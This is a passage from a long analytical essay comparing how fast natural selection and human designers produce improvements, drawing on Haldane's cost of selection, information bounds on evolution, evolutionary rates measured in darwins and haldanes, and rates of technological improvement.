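Calendar time is the obvious measure, but it depends on the organism. With twenty-five-year generations, the gene variant takes 19,200 years to spread, which is 42 million times as long as the programmer's afternoon. In a moth that breeds once a year, it takes 768 years, or 1.7 million times as long. In a bacterium that divides every twenty minutes, it takes eleven days, or 64 times as long. Counting generations instead removes these differences between organisms, but a program has no natural equivalent of a generation.

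Energy varies even more. The programmer's body uses about 1.4 million joules in four hours. Spreading the variant through a population of human-sized animals uses roughly four trillion times as much. But a bacterium needs very roughly a hundred-millionth of a joule to reproduce, so the same 768 generations of bacteria would use about one joule. That is about a million times less than the programmer uses, not counting her computer.

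A fairer unit might be the evaluation, meaning one test of one candidate. Over 768 generations, the variant passes through about 77 million lives, while the programmer runs one test. But those lives are also tests of every other variant in the population. If 100 useful variants are spreading at once, each one's share is 768,000 lives.

The programmer's bill is incomplete too. Suppose she learned to program in 10,000 hours and ran two tests an hour, and that her programming language and other tools took 10,000 person-years of work at the same rate. These numbers are invented, but they show how the ratio moves:

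| What the bill includes | Selection's tests | Programmer's tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the lives, and one test of the program | 76.8 million | 1 | 77 million to 1 |
| The variant's share of the lives | 768,000 | 1 | 768,000 to 1 |
| The same, plus all her training | 768,000 | 20,001 | 38 to 1 |
| The same, plus all the work on her tools | 768,000 | 40 million | 1 to 52 |
| Her training and tools divided among all their uses | 768,000 | about 3.5 | 219,000 to 1 |

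The last row assumes that she works 8,000 afternoons in her career and that so many people use the tools that her share is negligible. Selection's figure could also change a lot. At the theoretical ceiling of about five completed variants per generation, each variant would take only 20,000 lives. If only one particular mutation would work, it would first take about 17,000 generations for a copy to arise that escapes chance loss, adding 1.7 billion lives.

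Even the last row compares a 3% gain in offspring with an undo command, and nothing makes those equal amounts of progress.

### Why dividing is difficult

Yudkowsky first suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. Robin Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate, replied that this made little sense. Optimization power, measured in bits, doesn't increase with resources in any simple way. Someone guessing at random needs about a trillion tries to achieve 40 bits, and about a trillion trillion to achieve 80. Achieving 80 bits with twice the effort of 40 is therefore much more impressive than achieving 40, even though the ratio of bits to effort is the same.

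In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a ranking, in which one process beats another if it does better with the same resources. He was confident that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology. They probably would, but nobody can run that test. He also gives the engineers more experiments than evolution had, if each cell counts as one, since *The geologic history of primary productivity* estimates that only 10^39 to 10^40 cells have ever lived.

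Hanson preferred to ask how much extra output one more unit of input produces. In this example, that means comparing what a trained programmer adds in her next afternoon with what a population gains in its next generation. This measure, like counting only her afternoon, is useful for forecasting but doesn't explain where her ability came from.

### Delay and throughput

The 768 generations are a delay, and the fruit-fly figures showed that a long delay can go with a high throughput. In a steady stream,

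improvements finished per generation = improvements under way / generations each one takes

With 100 variants under way at once, one finishes about every eight generations. Designers can also produce more by working in parallel, but that doesn't shorten work whose steps must be done in order. A firm can hire a thousand programmers and get a thousand programs in an afternoon, but a program that needs a hundred afternoons, each building on the last, will still take a hundred days.

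Yudkowsky uses this distinction in his 2013 report to explain why human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. Selection on intelligence was probably much stronger in our ancestors than in earlier animals, and it could have acted on many genes at once. But only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, which leaves little time for long chains of dependent changes. He describes a complex organism as old, stable machinery under a "surface froth" of separate improvements.

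He suspects that human science is similar, and that it would benefit much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He admits this is an outsider's impression. One of his examples is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team that more than fifty thousand people joined at some point. The team voted on its moves and played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions, however, which weakens the evidence.

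Yudkowsky's figure of several million years for a complex adaptation measures delay, so it is the right one for someone waiting for a single intricate mechanism. Throughput matters more to a hospital worried about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, since any of several simple mutations may be enough to produce resistance.

### Rate of improvement and level reached

AI Impacts estimates that the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer moved 0.02 to 0.06 kilograms one metre per joule, and that their 1910 Model B moved 0.036 to 0.12. Efficiency therefore roughly doubled in seven years. An albatross was still far more efficient than either machine, even though aeroplanes were improving faster than birds.

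The argument in Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *Surprised by Brains* depends on this difference. A sceptic looking at early humans asks how anyone could compare their hand axes with a dividing cell. The believer answers that the humans have only just started. The sceptic suggests that brains may be good for making hand axes quickly but not for detailed work, and that returns must diminish eventually.

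Both positions are reasonable, because we can't tell from an early rate how long it will last. A machine with 1% of a bird's efficiency will catch up in about 47 years if its efficiency doubles every seven years. If the first doubling takes seven years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, it will need about seven centuries. An engineer who improves designs faster than selection does may still be behind it for a long time, so the fact that nobody can build a butterfly doesn't refute a claim about rates.

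### Who gets credit for the brain

A reader of *Evolutions Are Stupid* objected that if the snake gets no credit for evolving its rattle, the engineer deserves little credit for her brain. Another reader replied that she deserves no credit for having a brain but some for using it well.

Taken to its conclusion, the objection makes the comparison impossible. If selection gets credit for whatever brains produce, then it produced nuclear power stations and designers have produced nothing. If the time it took to evolve an engineer's brain counts towards her design time, then a design she finishes in an afternoon took billions of years plus an afternoon, and she can never be faster than selection, however quickly she works.

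As with inherited knowledge, the comparison is more useful if both sides start with whatever existed at a chosen date. If that date is 1900, for example, engineers start with brains and steam engines, and selection starts with every living genome.

The history of the brain still matters for a different question, which is what a slow process can build. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes a common argument that evolution was an outer process that built a much faster inner one, human thought, and that AI training might do something similar. He rejects that analogy. Whether or not it holds, the argument takes the difference in speed for granted.

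### A race with only one entrant

Natural selection does not favor traits because engineers want them. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) faced this problem in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* when they estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of human intelligence. Simulating every nervous system over a billion years, and finishing in one year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, compared with 10^16 for the fastest supercomputer of the time.

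Much of that evolution had little to do with intelligence, however. Immune systems evolved against parasites, and animals in dangerous environments often died before learning could benefit them. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer who avoided such waste might reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good way to choose among these figures. The computation needed to simulate the part of evolution that contributed to intelligence is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least 10^20, and uncertainty about how much detail a simulation needs adds to this.

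The mismatch works the other way too. Judged by selection's only standard, which is offspring, the undo command achieves nothing.

### One engineer, one species or everything alive

Yudkowsky compares his programmer with a single species. In *Optimization*, though, he argues that human engineers use vastly less time and material than "a global ecosystem of millions of species". Millions of species produce far more than one does and also use far more resources, so switching between the comparisons changes both the output and the resources attributed to natural selection.

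Engineers don't work alone either. A reader of that post wrote that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet he might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he would be lucky to make a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power station requires an economy and a history of science.

A fair comparison would match one species with one industry, or all of life with all of civilisation. The second comparison sets the roughly 10^11 people who have ever lived against at least 10^39 cells. Civilisation has therefore used about 10^28 times fewer lives, though most of those cells were microbes, and a microbe's life takes far fewer resources than a person's.

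The four accounts of designers' speed tend to rely on different measures, usually without stating them:

| Measure | Side it usually favours | Account that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish one complex design | Designers, by a huge factor | Foresight |
| Useful results per random change | Designers, but by less than simple arithmetic implies | Evolvability |
| Gain compared with all past work | Depends on how many users share the past work | Inherited knowledge |
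| Number of trials, and the time each takes | Designers | Blind trial and selection |
| Improvements under way at once, one species against one person | Selection | None |
| Energy used | Selection in bacteria, designers in large animals | None |
| Level reached so far | Depends on the task | None |

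## How fast natural selection can go

A population can spread many useful variants at once, so the time one variant takes to spread doesn't show how much a species can change in a thousand generations. But selection works through differences in survival and reproduction, and animals can have only so many young. Since the 1950s biologists have tried to work out how much change this allows. Early estimates put the maximum at about one gene replaced every 300 generations, or about one bit of information gained per generation. Later work has loosened both limits considerably.

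### Haldane's cost of selection

Haldane noted in a 1957 paper that breeders find it hard to select for every quality they want at once. A farmer who keeps only the best milkers has few animals left to choose from when selecting for meat. Haldane thought wild populations faced the same difficulty, and he calculated how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with another.

Suppose a fraction p of a population of N carries the better variant, and everyone else runs an extra risk s of dying before breeding. Selection then causes about s(1 − p)N deaths in that generation. Haldane called these selective deaths, and he included young that individuals fail to have. Meanwhile p rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives N/p deaths for each unit of increase in p, and s has cancelled out. Adding these up from the starting frequency p₀ until everyone has the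 variant gives

selective deaths per replacement ≈ N × ln(1/p₀)

Under stronger selection, more individuals die in each generation, but the favored variant spreads in fewer generations, so the total number of deaths barely changes. *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015) gives the example of a population of 1,000 in which one individual carries a variant with a 1% fitness advantage. About ten selective deaths occur in the first generation, and about 6,900 occur in total by the time the variant has spread through the population.

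The formula applies to organisms with one copy of each gene. In animals with two copies, each giving half the benefit, the cost doubles, to about 18N if the variant starts at one in ten thousand. A variant that helps only individuals with two copies costs about 10,000N, because two copies seldom meet while the variant is rare. Haldane took 30N as typical. He also guessed that selection could account for about 10% of deaths in the long run, so each generation supplies 0.1N selective deaths, and

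30N / 0.1N = 300 generations per replacement

This is the average spacing between completed replacements. Several can be under way together, but they all draw on the same supply of deaths.

Nelson allows at most 500,000 generations since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, which gives about 1,700 replacements in each line. Yet the two genomes differ at about 30 million sites. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968 that most such differences are neutral, meaning they spread by chance and need no selective deaths. Nelson accepts this but argues that Haldane's limit still applies to the differences that matter.

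### Objections to the 300 generations

Haldane's 10% was the gap in fitness between an average individual and one carrying every useful variant that was spreading at the time. If hundreds are spreading, no individual carries them all. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) describes how Warren Ewens corrected this in 1970 by using the best individual likely to exist. With variants that each raise fitness by 1% in a population of a million, the spacing between substitutions fell to around 20 generations.

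Competition can also reduce the number of extra deaths that selection requires. Where a hundred seedlings compete for one patch of light, ninety-nine will die whatever their genes, and selection affects only which one survives. If the population shrinks, the weaker types do nearly as well as the others. Biologists call this soft selection. Under hard selection, such as a frost that kills certain plants however few there are, the deaths threaten the population.

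In 1968 John Maynard Smith added that one death can remove several bad variants. If the less fit half of a population dies in each generation, the dead carry more bad variants than average, so each death contributes to many replacements at once. But he also assumed that the survivors could always produce enough young to refill the population. Matheson and colleagues point out that this assumption makes it unclear how much of the faster evolution in his model comes from removing several variants with each death.

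Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein restored a limit in 1971 by counting offspring. If each adult has k young left after accidents that have nothing to do with their genes, the shortest spacing is

generations per replacement = ln(1/p₀) / ln(k)

With p₀ at one in ten thousand and k at 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, the spacing is 97 generations. Haldane's own method gives 92 for organisms with one copy of each gene, so this limit isn't really three times looser than his. Unlike his, it doesn't depend on an ideal individual that may not exist. If k were 2, the spacing would be only 13 generations.

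So the 10% matters a lot, and Haldane had little evidence for it. Matheson and colleagues checked it against a field experiment with 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, under eight combinations of place, water and crowding. Between 8.5% and 95% of the deaths were selective, with the highest share in a dry, crowded planting in Madrid. Wild seeds often land where no seedling could grow, so the share in nature may be lower. The team also found no general formula for a speed limit when selection acts at more than one stage of life. For example, when a mature tree dies, it opens a gap where saplings can grow, which makes up for some of the loss.

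Nunney (2003), in *The cost of natural selection revisited*, tested the limit by simulation, using hard selection. The environment kept changing, so the population had to keep replacing its variants of one to seven genes or die out. Nunney looked for the shortest interval between replacements at which the population reliably survived. When ten new useful mutations per gene arose in every generation, populations could replace their variants of all seven genes every 40 generations. With one such mutation per gene in every generation, they could replace the variant of a single gene every 20 generations.

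Small populations did much worse. A population of 10,000 with a typical mutation rate could survive only if replacements were about 300 generations apart, and a population of 5,000 needed about 700 generations between them. Raising the maximum number of young per female from 10 to 500 made little consistent difference. Nunney's explanation is that chance kept eliminating the useful mutations while they were rare, and extra births did little to prevent this.

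### One bit per generation

In 1961, Kimura restated Haldane's argument in terms of information. A variant that goes from one individual in 1,024 to the whole population has doubled its share ten times, a gain of ten bits. De Vladar and Barton (2011) explain in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that Haldane's cost and the information gained by fixing a variant are the same quantity. If a population doubles by reproduction and half the young then die, a variant's share can at most double, so the gain is at most one bit per generation.

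Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates a similar limit that he derived in 1995. If each pair has n young on average, the species can gain in the long run at most about

log₂(n/2) bits per generation

If each pair has four young, a species can gain at most one bit per generation, and if each pair has sixteen, it can gain three. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. A species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed has gained one bit. All organs share the total, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Over two million years of 25-year generations, that would be under 80,000 bits, or ten kilobytes. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design compared with what it inherited from earlier mammals. He admits that his proof isn't rigorous.

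### Why sex might allow much more

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a very different result. Each genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. In every generation, the population doubles and the less fit half dies.

If G = 10,000 and the sites are set at random, individuals average 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of 50 (half the square root of G). The better half of the population averages about 5,040, so one round of selection in which the worse half dies raises the average by about 40 sites.

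Without sexual reproduction, offspring are nearly identical to their parents. After a few generations, the population consists of similar descendants of the fittest individuals, and further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains up to about one bit of information per generation.

With sex, two parents with 5,040 good sites each still have young that average 5,040, but each child gets a different mixture, so some have 5,090 and others 4,990. This restores the variation, and the next round of deaths raises the average by roughly another 40 good sites. This is why the gain is of the order of the square root of G. In an ideal, very large population with thorough mixing, almost every site would be good after about 200 generations, an average gain of around 25 good sites per generation. Half the young die with or without sex, but with sex each death removes more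 bad sites.

The number of bits gained per good site changes as selection proceeds. The first 40 sites raise the chance that any given site is good from 50% to 50.4%, which is worth only about half a bit over the whole genome. Later rounds yield far more, because fixing all 10,000 sites is worth 10,000 bits. Over 200 generations, that averages 50 bits per generation.

Worden replies that fitness is at least closer to a product than a sum, and a product is zero if any factor is zero. A protein works only if it folds properly, and it matters which sites in its gene are good, not just how many. Cells also depend on chains of chemical reactions in which each step needs its own enzyme. If one enzyme fails completely, good versions of the others can't compensate.

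This objection is strong where parts are all-or-nothing, but weaker where each variant makes a small difference. If every good site multiplied fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good sites would still be the fittest, the same half would die, and MacKay's result would be unchanged. He claimed only that the effects of small changes near the existing design roughly add up. That is plausible for a trait like height, which many genes influence slightly, but it poorly describes Yudkowsky's case, in which gene B is useless without gene A.

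### The 25-megabyte genome

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, posted on 4 November 2007, Yudkowsky used the one-bit limit to work out the amount of meaningful DNA that selection could protect from copying errors. His first premise was that mammals get about one bit of selection per generation. His second was "one mutation, one death", meaning that removing one harmful mutation takes one death, however severe the mutation is. He reasoned that a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 can spread to about 10,000 individuals before it kills one, while a severe mutation kills at once.

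Mammals make roughly one copying error per hundred million DNA letters per generation. Yudkowsky concluded from this that selection could maintain about a hundred million meaningful letters. Each letter holds two bits, so the information that specifies a human being would fit in 25 megabytes. The whole genome has about three billion letters, most of which he took to be junk.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his argument, and the results contradicted it. In the simulation, each pair had four children, genes mixed at random, and the fitter half of the children survived. Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would therefore quadruple that amount, rather than double it as Yudkowsky's argument implied.

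The mistake was in treating each death as if it removed only one mutation. LessWrong's summary of the dispute explains that individuals with more harmful mutations are more likely to die, so a death usually removes more than the average number. In a genome with G meaningful sites and an error rate of u per site, copying adds about uG errors per individual. Removing the worse half of a sexual population takes away roughly √G. The two balance when

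uG = √G, so G = 1/u²

If u is one in a hundred million, G would be about ten million billion sites, millions of times as many as the human genome has.

Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post and withdrew his calculation. He still believed that evolution has some limit on speed and complexity, because dogs don't seem more complex than dinosaurs and nobody sees species gaining thousands of bits per generation. Those observations may be right, but they aren't enough to calculate the limit.

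Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, derived the inverse-square result mathematically. He imagined a jailed geneticist who encodes a message in flies by selectively breeding them for many generations, then releases them for a friend outside to catch one and read its DNA. The longest message she can send measures how much information selection can put into a genome. Without sex, the limit grows only with the inverse of the mutation rate, u, as Yudkowsky had assumed. With sex, it grows with the inverse square, provided the population is larger than about 1/(4u). At the mammalian mutation rate, that means 25 million breeding animals, far more than geneticists estimate for most of human prehistory. The simulation therefore refuted the argument for 25 megabytes but did not show that the whole human genome is meaningful.

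### A general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that holds with or without sex and doesn't require fitness to be a sum:

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

- D is the information in the population, in bits. It measures how far selection has changed the probabilities of the population's possible genetic make-ups from what they would be if only chance and mutation acted. ΔD is the gain in one generation.
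- N is the number of individuals.
- k is the number of parents per offspring that selection helps to choose. It is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents.
- C is the cost, which measures how unequally different genotypes reproduce. The angle brackets mean its expected value.

To calculate C, let x be the share of the population with a given genotype, and let w be the average number of offspring per individual with that genotype, divided by the population average. C is the sum of x × w × log₂(w) over all genotypes. If everyone reproduces equally, C is zero. If half the population has 12% more offspring than average and half has 12% fewer, C is about 0.01 bits. If half has twice the average and half has none, C is one bit.

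With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.01 bits, the bound is

2 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 200 bits per generation

That is for the whole population. A typical genome can't contain more information than the population does, and the body can't contain more than the genome does.

A population comes near the bound only when selection on each gene is weak. For example, if one of 100 asexual individuals has a useful variant and only that individual breeds, the variant reaches the whole population in one generation, for a gain of log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. C is also 6.6 bits, so the bound would have allowed 664 bits. The gain is far smaller because selection picked the same parent for all 100 offspring, which made the choices redundant.

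Weak selection leaves most of the variant's rise and fall to chance and only shifts the odds of where it ends up, so it uses little of the variation in fitness to control its path. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of C, while the strongest selection may gain as little as one. Kimura and Worden reached much stricter limits because they left chance out of their calculations.

Weak selection on many genes can change a trait a great deal, even though each gene contributes almost nothing. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 genes that affected the same trait. Selection eventually held about 0.088 bits at each gene, so the better variant was present about two times in three instead of one in two. A typical individual therefore had around 670 good variants, whereas chance alone would give about 500 and hardly ever more than 550. The genes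 together held 88 bits, which required only 0.0012 bits per generation.

The 200 bits are an upper limit, and the proof doesn't imply that real populations get near it. Hledík and colleagues calculate that, with C at 0.03 bits, the bound would allow our ancestors to have gained information equal to 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. Some of the variation in fitness also goes toward removing new harmful mutations, which maintains old information without adding any. Selection is also less effective because of interference between neighbouring variants, which Weissman and Barton calculated.

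### Adaptation in wild populations

*Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* (Shaw, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) lists wild populations that adapted to metals in soil, herbicides, predators or severe drought within 5 to 20 generations. These cases are consistent with Haldane's calculation, in which the number of deaths needed for a variant to spread depends on how common it is at the start. If 10% of a population already carries the variant, its spread requires only 2.3N deaths in organisms with one copy of each gene.

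Shaw and colleagues also measured adaptation under ordinary conditions. They crossed partridge peas from three prairie sites in Minnesota and Iowa, planted the seeds near where the parents had grown, and counted how many seeds each one produced. Some families did better than others in each of the three years. By weighting the families by their success, the researchers estimated that selection had raised average fitness by 8% to 27% within one generation, depending on the site and year.

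If fitness rose 10% every generation, with one generation a year, it would grow nearly 14,000-fold in a century, so such gains don't keep compounding. Changes in growing conditions from year to year usually affected average fitness more than selection did, and families that did well in one year often did poorly in another.

The peas suggest that a cost (C) of 0.01 bits is modest. Gains of 8% to 27% imply enough variation between families for C to be roughly 0.06 to 0.2 bits. But nobody knows how much of that variation leads to lasting new adaptation.

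Other species may have much less inherited variation in fitness. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, used 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns and estimated that this variation, measured over a lifetime, was effectively zero. The estimate was very uncertain, so the terns may still have been adapting, but too slowly for the study to detect.

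Ancient DNA covers longer periods. Colbran and colleagues found 31 strong signals of selection in human populations, which show that selection has changed the frequency of many variants over the past several thousand years. The number of signals depends partly on how many skeletons were available and how strong a change had to be to stand out, so it can't be converted into bits per generation. Weak selection on thousands of genes, which is the most efficient kind according to the theory, is also the hardest to detect.

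### What the limits mean for the comparison with design

Biologists could narrow the range by finding out what share of deaths is selective in wild animals with few young, and whether the effects of variants spreading together usually add up or depend on one another. They could also follow several similar populations for many generations. Hledík and colleagues define information by how predictable selection makes the outcome, so it should show up as similar changes in separate populations. Biologists can also compare the activity of real genes with that of random DNA to see how much selection had to specify.

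The surviving limits are all upper bounds on the speed of selection, so none of them contradicts the claim that design is faster. Suppose a mechanism took 1,000 bits to specify. At one bit per generation, a species with 25-year generations would need 25,000 years. At 200 bits per generation it would need 125 years, which is still more than 250,000 times as long as a programmer's afternoon.

The limits don't prove the claim either. The bound grows with population size, so a billion bacteria could in principle gain millions of bits in a generation. The bound can't rule out fast selection in microbes, though without regular sex they would stay far below it. The failure of the one-bit limit removes one argument that selection must always be slow. Yudkowsky's argument about gene A and gene B doesn't depend on that limit. The efficiency of weak selection on many genes does little to weaken his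 argument, because a gene that is useless without another gives no advantage by itself.

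## Measured rates of change in organisms and in technology

The limits on selection set a maximum rate of change, and a population may evolve far more slowly. Fossils, field records, old tools and price lists show how fast organisms and technologies have actually changed. Comparing a horse with an arrowhead requires a unit that applies to both, and biologists use two such units.

### The darwin and the haldane

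J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin in 1949. A trait changes at one darwin if it grows or shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years. If its average size goes from x₁ to x₂,

rate in darwins = ln(x₂ / x₁) / millions of years taken

If the average arrowhead in a region lengthens from 40 to 44 millimetres in 200 years, it changes at about 480 darwins, which is the natural logarithm of 1.1 (0.095) divided by 0.0002 million years. Haldane's figure for fossil horses was about 0.04 darwins, or 4% per million years.

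The haldane measures change in standard deviations per generation. A standard deviation describes how much individuals typically differ from the average, and selection can only work on such differences. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, illustrates the unit with human height, taking the average to be 170.7 cm in his own generation and 171.6 cm in his students'. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so height changed by a tenth of a standard deviation in one generation, or 0.1 haldanes. Better food may explain the increase, so Gingerich doesn't claim that people evolved.

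If a generation is twenty-five years, the same change in height comes to 200 darwins, 5,000 times the rate for horses. But the horses changed over 5 to 14 million years, and the people over one generation.

### Why measured rates fall as the interval grows

Gingerich found that measured rates of evolution fall as the time interval lengthens, throughout the record. Studies covering 10 to 100 generations give rates of about 0.1 to 0.01 haldanes. Fossil studies covering a hundred to a million generations give rates of 0.01 to 0.000001 haldanes.

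A trait's measured rate of change can depend on the length of the interval. If a trait alternately rises and falls by 0.1 standard deviations each generation, its rate is 0.1 haldanes over one generation but only about 0.001 over 101, because the net change is still 0.1. A trait that wanders at random gets farther, but its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of time, so its rate over 100 generations is about a tenth of its rate over one.

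The rate stays the same at every interval only if the trait keeps changing in one direction. The geneticist D. S. Falconer produced such a trend in mice by selecting for heavier animals in every generation. His six heavy lines changed at about 0.11 haldanes, whether Gingerich measured them over one generation or many.

Most fossil lineages seem to fluctuate rather than change steadily in one direction. According to *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), changes in fossil series are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, though on still longer scales the pattern is closer to random wandering. Gingerich attributes this to bodies having limits. The smallest and largest living mammals, a shrew and the blue whale, are about 100 standard deviations apart in the logarithm of body weight. A lineage that moved steadily at 0.1 haldanes would cover that distance in a thousand generations,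 and mammals have had around ten million generations since the dinosaurs died out.

Part of the decline in measured rates over longer intervals is arithmetic, because a rate is change divided by time. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed six well-known data sets and found that differences in the interval alone explained over 99% of the decline. They recommend looking at how much change accumulates over a given time.

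Comparing a short technological record with a long fossil record can be very misleading. If a tool changes by 5% over fifty years and a fossil tooth changes by 5% over a million, the tool's rate is 976 darwins and the tooth's is 0.05. The ratio of 20,000 to one comes entirely from the lengths of the two records, and the tooth may have changed by 5% many times during the million years.

### Artifacts and animals over equal intervals

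The anthropologist Charles Perreault allowed for this problem in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012). He collected 573 rates of change in artifacts from archaeological studies, including the widths of stone points, the thickness of cooking pots and the lengths of Iroquois longhouses, and compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. He used darwins because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and because the length of a generation is unclear for artifacts such as pots.

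The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for artifacts and 3,187 for animals. Artifact rates also fell as the interval grew, so Perreault fitted a line to each group and compared the two lines at the same interval:

| Interval | Artifacts, in darwins | Animals, in darwins | Typical change in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 76,104 | 1% in both |
| One year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 2.2% against 1.5% |
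| 1,000 years | 349 | 61 | 42% against 6% |

Artifacts changed about 1.5 times as fast as animals over a year and nearly six times as fast over a thousand years. The gap widened because change accumulated more steadily in artifacts. Perreault suggests that some of the quick changes in animals may also have been temporary, non-genetic responses to food or weather.

Many of the animals breed far more often than people do, so he repeated the comparison per generation, counting a human generation as twenty years and leaving out the fossils. Artifacts then changed faster than animals at every interval. His fitted lines imply that they changed roughly forty times as fast, close to the estimate of fifty that Boyd and his co-authors cite.

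These figures may understate the speed of culture. When pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their methods or other people moved in, so the sample probably misses some of the fastest changes. But Perreault also excluded animals from laboratories and from places that people had disturbed, which leaves out some fast evolution. Darwins measure any change in size, whether or not it is an improvement, so a pot made thinner to heat faster counts the same as one made thinner to follow fashion.

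### Songs, novels, medical articles and cars

In a 2020 study, the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi, Ben Lambert and other colleagues tested the impression that modern culture changes much faster than Iroquois pottery. They used 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from the *British Medical Journal*, according to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*. Each collection covered about fifty or sixty years. The team tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and how often novels dealt with grief.

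Leroi and his colleagues found that culture changed about as fast as a dozen animal populations, including Darwin's finches and peppered moths. Biologists had studied these animals because they hoped to see evolution happening, so the animals' rates of change are probably near the upper end of natural rates. Leroi thinks audiences like only a moderate amount of novelty. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, then sounds fresh again and returns to the charts, so large changes from year to year add up to little over fifty years.

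Perreault objected that most of these animals have a new generation about once a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), he argued that culture should be compared with a species that lives as long as humans do, and that by that comparison culture evolves much faster. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of his cultural traits changed faster than human biology. But he thought a year was also a fair generation time for pop songs, since musicians need about that long to write and release songs inspired by earlier ones.

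Perreault and Leroi disagree mostly because they ask different questions. Perreault asks what culture adds to a long-lived animal, while Leroi asks whether songs and moths change in similar ways. Neither study covers computers or phones, for which Leroi's team had no suitable data. Leroi said he would almost certainly find that computers evolve very fast compared with organisms.

### How quickly people spread over the Earth

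Perreault later tried to measure how much culture helps people adapt to new places. People live on about 51 million square miles of land, roughly as much as all other mammals combined and about twice as much as the grey wolf, the next most widespread mammal. In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), he estimated how long an ordinary group of mammals would have needed to spread as far.

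He compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and combined them into genera, families and orders. Larger groups occupy more land, and they have usually also existed for longer, split into more species and evolved a wider variety of body sizes. Perreault modelled how range relates to each of these three signs of evolutionary change, then worked out what a range as large as ours would normally require. The answer was about 88 million years and some 2,200 species, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. *Homo sapiens* did it in about 300,000 years as one species, and

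88,000,000 / 300,000 ≈ 300

ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* reports that Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of cultural groups. Each human group specialises in its own surroundings, though the species as a whole lives nearly everywhere. An independent comparison in *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* found that the average mammal species' range is nearly 250 times larger than the average ethnolinguistic group's.

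The factor of 300 depends on the starting date. Counting from the spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago would raise it to nearly 1,500. The link between age and range may also be weak. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* examined 26,345 lineages and found that older species have larger ranges, but that the effect is modest. That study compared single species, whereas Perreault mostly needed whole groups of species, so it doesn't refute his estimate, but it is a reason to treat 88 million years as approximate.

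Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, welcomed the attempt to quantify the idea. He agreed that culture was probably important but cautioned that the cause could instead be cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some combination of these. The calculation compares humans with other mammals, which differ from humans in all these ways.

### How fast technologies improve

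Studies of modern technology usually measure cost or performance. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tracks the inflation-adjusted cost of 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. Costs tended to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, quickly in information technology and slowly in beer production and offshore gas pipelines.

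Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues measured performance in 28 areas of technology and found improvement rates from about 3% to 65% a year, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) gives two of these rates. The work that tractor engines got from a gallon of fuel improved by 2.77% a year between 1920 and 1964, and the speed of internet transmission improved by 35.93% a year between 1965 and 2004.

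Most technologies have no such records. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) therefore estimates rates of improvement from patents. It sorts nearly all American patents into 1,757 areas and calculates how central each area's patents are in the citation network, a measure that had predicted improvement well in 30 areas with measured rates. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. Most of the fastest areas are in software, where direct measurements of performance are rare.

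Such rates convert easily into darwins. If performance doubles every two years,

ln 2 / 0.000002 = about 350,000 darwins
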